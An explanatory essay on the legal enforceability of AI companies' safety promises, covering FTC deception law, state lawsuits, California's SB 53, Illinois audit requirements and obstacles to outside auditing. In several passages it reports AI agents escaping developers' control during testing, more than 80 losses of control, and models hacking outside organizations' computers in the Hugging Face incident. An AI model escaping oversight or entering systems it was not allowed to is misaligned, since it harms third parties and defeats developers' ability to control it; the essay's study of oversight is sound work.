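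Companies can also make promises that are easier to keep. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge partly with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and promised to report whether it meets them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so the roadmap depends almost entirely on reputation. They think the roadmap is still better than a pledge the company would not have honored, and they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But a missed goal would attract much less attention than a broken pledge to pause, and Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress.

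## Which safety promises can the law already enforce?

A company can't fully control whether its words have legal consequences, even if it describes its goals as "not hard commitments", as Anthropic does with its roadmap. Governments can sue a company for false statements about safety. California also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In general, it is much easier to take legal action over a false statement about what a company does than over a broken promise about what it will do.

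### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers what AI companies tell their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1983 policy statement that deception has three elements:

1. a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
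2. consumers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances;
3. materiality, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company's website says "We test every model before release" and "We aim to lead the industry on safety", but its internal records show that it released a coding model without any safety tests.

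| Element | "We test every model before release" | "We aim to lead the industry on safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead? | Yes, because one untested release makes it false | Probably not, unless the company had no such aim |
| How would a reasonable customer read it? | As a fact about the company's practice | As ordinary self-praise |
| Material? | Presumably, because the FTC presumes that express claims are | Doubtful, because it gives a customer little to rely on |

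The company could still argue over the wording. It might call the coding model an update, much as Google first said that its existing evaluations covered Deep Think. It might also point to tests of the model's speed, though customers who read about testing on a safety page would expect safety tests. It would have a better defense if it had run even a brief, weak safety test, because it didn't promise tests of any particular quality. It could also try to show that customers didn't care about testing, which is more plausible for people who use a chatbot to write emails than for a hospital.

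To challenge the aspirational sentence, the FTC would need evidence of what the company really intended. An email in which an executive calls the safety page "just for the press" would help, especially if the company had also closed its safety team.

Promises about the future are harder to enforce than either column of the table suggests. A promise such as "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" is not deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant it, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pause pledge would therefore be difficult to challenge as deception. A company that secretly ignored a pledge still on its website would face much greater legal risk, which gives companies a reason to be open when they withdraw a pledge.

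A company may pay little for a first offense. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC has had fewer ways to recover money for a first breach of section 5. It often settles such cases with an order about future conduct, and breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and paid no fine, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

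FTC orders can also make outside monitoring compulsory. One order required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective in a period that included December 2015, when Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. An FTC order could require audits of an AI company too, but it would need to address how the auditors are chosen and paid.

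### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), published on September 30, 2026. Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

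On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The agency has said only that it is relying on its authority over unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers. It has not publicly named a safety promise that it thinks either company broke. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, because investigators could compare the companies' assurances with records of what went wrong.

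The same documents could support an unfairness case, which doesn't require a promise. The FTC would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. An unfairness case may suit the hacking incidents better, since the organizations whose computers the models entered may not have bought anything from the developer or relied on its assurances.

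Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also co-chairs the task force that oversees the White House accord. The accord has no penalty for a signatory that falsely tells customers it has hired an outside auditor, but the statement could be deceptive under section 5, and the FTC could act on it. But enforcement may depend on an administration's priorities and its relations with each company. Anthropic has already warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny.

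### Suits by states and nonprofits

States have their own consumer-protection laws and have been quicker to sue. In June 2026 Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led suit against OpenAI, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

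At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). These cases are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, not the promises about catastrophic risk made at Seoul or in safety frameworks. They could still be costly, since Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

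California's suit of November 16 comes much closer to testing a safety promise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

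California cites its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't address the charge of misleading the public. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was false whatever happened at other companies. The state still has to prove its allegations.

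Even a prosecutor can have trouble getting internal evidence from a company. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state may have seen less internal evidence from OpenAI than METR has seen from Anthropic by invitation. A court can order a company to produce more, but that takes time.

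Four nonprofits have tried a different argument against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies are knowingly building something they can't control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult here. If the argument succeeds, companies might also become less frank about danger, which would make evaluators' work harder.

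OpenAI has an obligation that most of its rivals don't, because it began as a charity and the purpose stated in a charity's founding documents can have legal force. In September 2025, while OpenAI was seeking to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that its charitable mission required the safe deployment of AI and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). California later said that it had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritize safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's published conditions included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release.

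### Statements to investors, and why a pledge is rarely a contract

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement for a public offering without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For most other statements to investors, they have to prove intent or recklessness. A company that says "we test every model before release" in its registration statement therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that says it only on its blog.

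Aspirational statements are also weak evidence in shareholder lawsuits. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had publicized its high ethical standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly because it considered such a code "inherently aspirational".

Securities law also encourages companies to describe dangers, because investors can't easily complain later about a risk the company disclosed. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of November 10, 2026, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits used that warning as evidence against Anthropic, so a disclosure that protects the company against investors may also help other plaintiffs sue it.

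Contract law is of limited use. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange and to intend to be bound. Nobody gave the companies anything, in the legal sense, in exchange for the White House or Seoul commitments, and a court would probably treat them as statements of policy. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But a member of the public would struggle to show what they did because a company had promised to test its models for biological weapons risks, or what they lost when it didn't.

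The Bangladesh Accord avoided these problems because the brands signed an agreement with named unions that could take them to arbitration. An AI company's large customers could get a similar power by writing its safety framework into their contracts. A bank, for example, could then claim damages or end its contract early if the developer broke the framework. This would give the bank a reason to check that the developer was complying, though the terms would probably be confidential and the bank could agree to waive them.

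### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires each *large frontier developer* (the law's term) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This makes it illegal for a company to break the rules it wrote for itself in that framework.

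New York followed with the RAISE Act and, before the act could take effect, amended it to resemble California's law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers have the same duties under the Act if they don't sign.

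| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | For the framework duty, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue minimum |
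| What must they publish? | The framework, plus a report on each new or substantially modified model | A framework and reports on models | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to manage risk; full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| Must they follow their own text? | Yes | Yes | Code signatories commit to do so; the Act itself imposes duties on risk |
| Must outsiders evaluate the models? | No, but the company must describe its approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | No general requirement | Usually yes under the code, with exceptions |
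| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025 and the power to fine since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

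Federal efforts to override state AI laws could still weaken the first two columns.

### What California's law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address. They include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. A covered company with no framework would break the law, so California has made the central promise that companies made in Seoul a legal duty for those it covers.

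The law is less demanding about a framework's contents. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject on the list, but the list sets no minimum standard of safety. The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would not cover a promise to protect children or watermark images.

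An evaluator will find several other provisions useful:

- When a company releases a new model, it has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.
- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- It may redact trade secrets and security information from these documents, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.
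- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.

The rule on redactions resembles METR's right, negotiated with Anthropic, to tell readers when something important is missing. But the rule covers only documents that companies publish to comply with the law, so it would not automatically cover a report by METR. The 30-day period is more of a problem, because a company could loosen a rule on the day of a launch and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the company against an outdated version.

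The ban on misleading statements goes further than section 5 in one way, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that consumers would have acted differently. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. California State Assembly records show that legislators added this exemption late in the process, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

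That penalty is tiny compared with the cost of keeping a serious promise. In the earlier example, a company stood to lose $200 million by holding back a model. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would be half of one percent of that, so the company would launch unless the breach counted as hundreds of violations or brought other losses. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum of 3% is $600 million, which would make waiting worthwhile if the chance of paying it were above one in three.

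An official finding that a company broke its own framework could have consequences beyond the fine. It would be much harder to dismiss than a blog post or a scorecard, and could lead customers and investors to react. SB 53's main value may be that it gives somebody the authority to decide whether a company kept its commitments.

### The hack that broke no disclosure rule

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in SB 53 seven months after the law took effect. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most of the definition depends on physical harm or a catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to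 elicit it.

The hack triggered none of the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This was a considerable change, since OpenAI had supported the law only after the governor signed it, although only days remained in the legislative session.

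California's attorney general then sued over the hack under older, more general laws. Those laws don't depend on a narrow definition of an AI incident, and they let the state challenge assurances that OpenAI gave outside its safety framework. But the state has to prove that these assurances were misleading or that the testing endangered the public, whereas under SB 53 it only has to prove that a company failed to follow its framework.

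### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project tried to use SB 53 in that way in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI maintained that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded that the model lacked this ability, based on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

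The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The second point seems stronger, because a company that writes its own rules can fix an ambiguous one before relying on it, whereas benchmark results don't settle what counts as a long period.

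The good-faith exception covers statements, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed it had complied, the exception could excuse it for saying so. But if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's good faith would not make the release lawful, though it might reduce the fine.

A court would also have to decide whether the safety report explained the framework or changed it. If the change was material, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification. The law doesn't specify how judges should treat an unclear framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they also hesitate to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. Both principles could apply here, because OpenAI wrote the framework and would also face the punishment.

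The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed, so the most important provision of SB 53 remains largely untested. The Midas Project can publish its analysis, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so an outside complainant can do little alone.

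### Does this reward vague promises?

A company that can be fined only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that commit it to little. Loose wording like xAI's "may utilize" carries almost no legal risk, while Anthropic's first pause pledge would have exposed it to a legal claim. Anthropic's separate, less detailed document for SB 53 suggests that companies have noticed this difference in risk, though Anthropic may also have wanted to stay free to revise its voluntary policy.

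A vague framework also has disadvantages for a company. Customers and recruits may prefer a company with clear rules, a vague framework can get a lower score on scorecards, and employees need to know what to do when a test result is alarming. A $1 million fine is also a weak reason to rewrite a whole framework. Lawyers may worry more about the publicity and lawsuits that could follow an official finding, and vigorous enforcement by California would increase both threats. Raising the fine without setting standards for what frameworks must contain could therefore make them vaguer.

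SB 53 limits the problem a little by requiring companies to address thresholds, safeguards and the other listed subjects. A prosecutor could argue that a framework that only says what a company might do doesn't describe an approach. But a company could still write several pages about how its experts use their judgment without giving an evaluator anything definite to check.

The European approach is better designed for this. Under the code, a developer has to define levels of systemic risk and explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office can challenge that reasoning even if the company has followed its own framework. This comes close to combining a compliance review with an adequacy review. The code also generally calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified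 evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few of them exist.

Companies can still decline to sign the code. Meta refused all of it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta remains subject to the AI Act and has to show by other means that it manages the risks of any covered model, which could lead to more questions from the AI Office. The prospect of this extra scrutiny gives companies a useful incentive to sign.

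California could adopt part of this without writing detailed safety rules. It could require each framework to specify, for every threshold, which test results count as reaching it, who decides, and what the company must do next. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, and some would choose badly. But the attorney general would have a rule to enforce, and companies would have less room to reinterpret it after a launch.

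## Why is outside monitoring hard to make a legal duty?

California and New York make large AI developers follow their own safety frameworks, but neither state requires them to hire anyone to check that they do. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in January 2028. Several earlier bills lost their audit clauses or failed altogether, and Congress has not yet passed an audit requirement. Most of the obstacles look manageable if an auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own rules, but they are much more serious if someone outside the company has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

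### What legislators have tried

California made the first major attempt with *SB 1047*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026, according to its official summary. Auditors would have certified reports that assessed compliance, listed any breaches and recommended improvements, according to Inside Global Tech.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous (The Hill). He also worried about curtailing innovation (Michigan Public, 2024). The veto blocked the bill's audit clause too, though his stated reasons concerned which models the bill covered and how strictly. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted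 to having a policy, publishing it and following it. California enacted roughly those requirements a year later in SB 53.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required auditors to check each year whether a company followed its own safety protocol and to send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit clause before the bill passed, and they did the same with an audit clause in a law on companion chatbots. The July 2026 analysis *SB 813*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that California had never enacted an audit requirement for AI "despite numerous attempts".

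| Proposal | Outside checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Yearly audit from 2026 | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Yearly audit, in an earlier version | Became law without the audit |
| Great American AI Act, US House, 2026 | Audits twice a year by federally licensed firms | Discussion draft |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Became law in July |
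| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | No duty to hire an auditor, but rules on who can be one | Became law in September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act, US Senate, 2026 | Mandatory safety reviews | One senator blocked a quick vote |

Illinois has made outside monitoring a legal duty, though a fairly modest one. An auditor with expertise in frontier models will report each year on whether a company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If it violates the law, including by failing to have the audit done, it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

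The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the system that produced many false readings.

### A test that a court can apply

Punishing a company for failing a test is hard to justify if nobody could state the test in advance. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An auditor would have had to estimate how likely a model was to help with, say, a biological attack, and then decide how much risk was unreasonable. There is no agreed method for making that estimate and no agreed limit to compare it with. Anthropic expected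 outside testing to become a legal requirement, but it wrote in a 2024 statement quoted by the California Assembly committee that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today".

Courts often apply vague standards. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and judges work out what that means from expert evidence and the facts of the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried them. An AI developer could lose a similar case for skipping a test that its rivals also skip. But auditors have a much harder task than the *Hooper* court did, because they have to reach a verdict before anything has gone wrong.

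Illinois mostly avoids the problem by testing each company against its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as checks that companies comply "with their own standards". This would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor would have had to say whether OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards. The state would have received that answer without first opening an investigation. But the answer might have come a year after the release, and this approach doesn't make vague frameworks any clearer.

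Under the House draft, auditors would also assess whether a company's framework is adequate. That requires a standard from outside the company, and people disagree about who should write it. An earlier version of California's SB 813 assigned the task to a seven-member state commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that no seven people could cover every use of AI. The criticism was fair, because the commission would have set standards for hospitals and banks as well as frontier models. In the final law, legislators replaced the commission with working groups under an existing state agency, which has until 2028 to start selecting auditors.

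### Trade secrets, security and privilege

Each person who can see how a company trains its models adds to the risk of a leak, and one page of technical detail could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Courts take trade secret claims seriously. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government might have to pay for disclosing them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

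But those cases were about disclosure, and an auditor can inspect a secret without publishing it. Monsanto also lost the part of its case about data it had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. A legislature is therefore in a much stronger position if it sets clear rules before an audit than if it changes them afterwards.

The Illinois bill gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for the most sensitive files, but a company could also use them to make an audit slow and unpleasant. The bill's bigger weakness is that the state also gets a redacted copy of the audit report. As in California, the company must describe and justify its redactions, but the audit provisions don't give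 the auditor a right like METR's to say whether the redactions mattered.

Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal is better on this point. Evaluators would publish a view on whether a company's redactions to its risk report were appropriate and whether they mattered. They could not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would otherwise be largely free to publish. That exception could still cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment.

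Legal privilege is a less discussed obstacle to outside monitoring, but it may cause more trouble. A company's communications with its lawyers to get legal advice are normally confidential, but if the company shows them to an outsider, it usually loses that protection, and people suing it can then demand them too. A company facing lawsuits, such as OpenAI, therefore has good reason to keep auditors from seeing anything its lawyers wrote. A company could also abuse the rule by having lawyers supervise its safety assessments to try to keep them confidential.

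In 2006, Congress allowed banks to give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI auditors would probably have to come from Congress. Federal courts apply federal privilege law in most cases about federal law, so a state law could not fully protect a company there.

### Compelled speech and private regulators

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts have applied it to reports about risk. California passed a law that required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content, even though the reports went to the state attorney general on request and not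 to the public. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a law requiring it to assess catastrophic risks.

The usual reply relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows the government to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. The Supreme Court applied this rule more narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centers that California had required to tell clients about state-funded abortions.

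A law that requires compliance reviews seems likely to survive a legal challenge because the reviews address factual questions, such as whether a company tested a model before May 10. A law that makes a company publish a judgment about whether its safeguards are adequate is more vulnerable, because the acceptability of the remaining risk is a controversial matter of opinion.

Illinois may have taken an unnecessary legal risk by requiring companies to publish the auditor's report on their own websites. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made manufacturers state when their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. A developer could make a similar objection to publishing an auditor's criticism under its own name. The objection would be much weaker if the state published the reports.

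The Constitution also limits how much public power Congress can give to private parties. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court has since allowed private bodies to help an agency when the agency makes the final decision, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped run a telephone subsidy.

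An auditor who only reports on a company exercises little public power. In Illinois, the attorney general decides whether to sue, and a court decides whether to impose a fine. Letting a private firm block a model's release on its own authority would raise a serious constitutional question, at least under federal law (states have their own rules on delegation). The House draft mostly avoids this difficulty because a federal agency would license the auditors and refer problems to the attorney general or another regulator.

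### Who would do the audits?

California's main technology and business associations wrote in a joint letter that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for conducting audits, no framework for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources. These groups mostly oppose audit laws, but their description is fair. When Fathom, the organization behind SB 813, proposed private certifiers for AI, it estimated that only a handful of bodies were qualified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Fathom counted itself among them, so it had an interest in the bill.

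The shortage of auditors looks less severe given how few audits would be needed. The Illinois law, like California's, covers only the largest developers. Suppose ten companies qualify. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of work. If a full compliance audit took ten times as much, auditing ten companies once a year would require about 50 auditors. The House draft, with two audits a year, might require up to 100. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a legislature could start with the largest developers without waiting for a large auditing profession to develop.

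Licensing of auditors is further behind. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California has until January 1, 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors, after which unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due a year before California's registry deadline.

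It is also unclear who could sue an auditor who misses something. A small nonprofit that wrongly cleared a company could not pay if the company's model then caused $1 billion of damage, and the fear of such a claim might keep good evaluators out of the field. Accountants had this problem too. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make careless accountants liable to every lender who relied on their work, for fear of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". AI laws could limit damages and require auditors to carry insurance up to that limit. Complete immunity would be a mistake because it would give auditors less reason to be thorough.

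### States, Washington and foreign rivals

Companies that operate in many states dislike having different rules in each. TechNet, a technology trade association, told California legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of independent verification, and that developers might face several incompatible sets of "best practices", which would waste time and money without making anyone safer.

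For frontier developers, this is still mostly a prediction. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use almost the same thresholds, and only Illinois requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law on incident reporting and audits if that law were at least roughly as strict.

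Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Amodei called "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Supreme Court also gives states considerable room to regulate what companies sell within their borders. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states.

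Congress could override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one of the newer proposals, the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would give auditors full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

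If Congress passed the draft as written, outside monitoring would probably improve, because audits would be twice as frequent as in Illinois and cover more. The danger is that negotiators will keep the override but drop the audits. Legislators have removed audit clauses from bills several times, and companies are already objecting to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

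Competition with China is the most common argument against any American rule that could slow developers down. It has some force against a law that makes companies wait for permission to release a model, but very little against a yearly audit of what a company has already done, which costs money and staff time but does not delay a release. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act falls between the two. It would give the government compulsory access to frontier models, but no power to block a release or make a company fix the problems the government found, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. Trump's executive order on the subject only invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing, up to 30 days before release.

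### Who wants an audit law?

Industry lobbying has hurt audit bills, but the industry is divided. TechNet opposed SB 813 outright, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Business Software Alliance opposed the final bills. But OpenAI supported both California bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. In June 2026 Amodei called for AI to be regulated like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

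Some people distrust this support because large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small rival. A rule that applied to every developer would help entrench the leading companies. But the Illinois law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and an audit is a small cost for any company above that level. The risk would grow if legislators lowered the threshold or if big customers started requiring audits from every developer.

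A legal duty could also make companies less frank. METR learned of Anthropic's private doubts about its research speed because Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report. If such reports had to go to a prosecutor, lawyers would edit them first, and employees might stop writing down their worries. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration agrees not to use them as evidence for penalties, except in cases of accidents and crimes. AI laws could protect voluntary reports in the same way and require a separate audit of companies' formal promises. The Illinois bill gives limited protection by exempting incident reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests.

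A single senator stopped the most recent attempt in Washington. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if anyone objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected. Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

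The objection is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted, since there was no vote. The wider negotiations are better evidence of the political difficulty. Two weeks earlier, negotiators had been working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By September 29 those talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

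### How accountants and bank examiners got in

Public companies in the United States have had to let outside accountants check their books since the 1930s. Congress imposed the duty after the 1929 crash, when investors who had lost fortunes wanted protection. Accountants were already auditing most companies on the New York Stock Exchange, so the law extended a common practice. Congress could also enforce the duty by barring companies without audited accounts from selling new securities to the public. Accountants who approved false figures in an offering could be liable to investors unless they had investigated with reasonable care.

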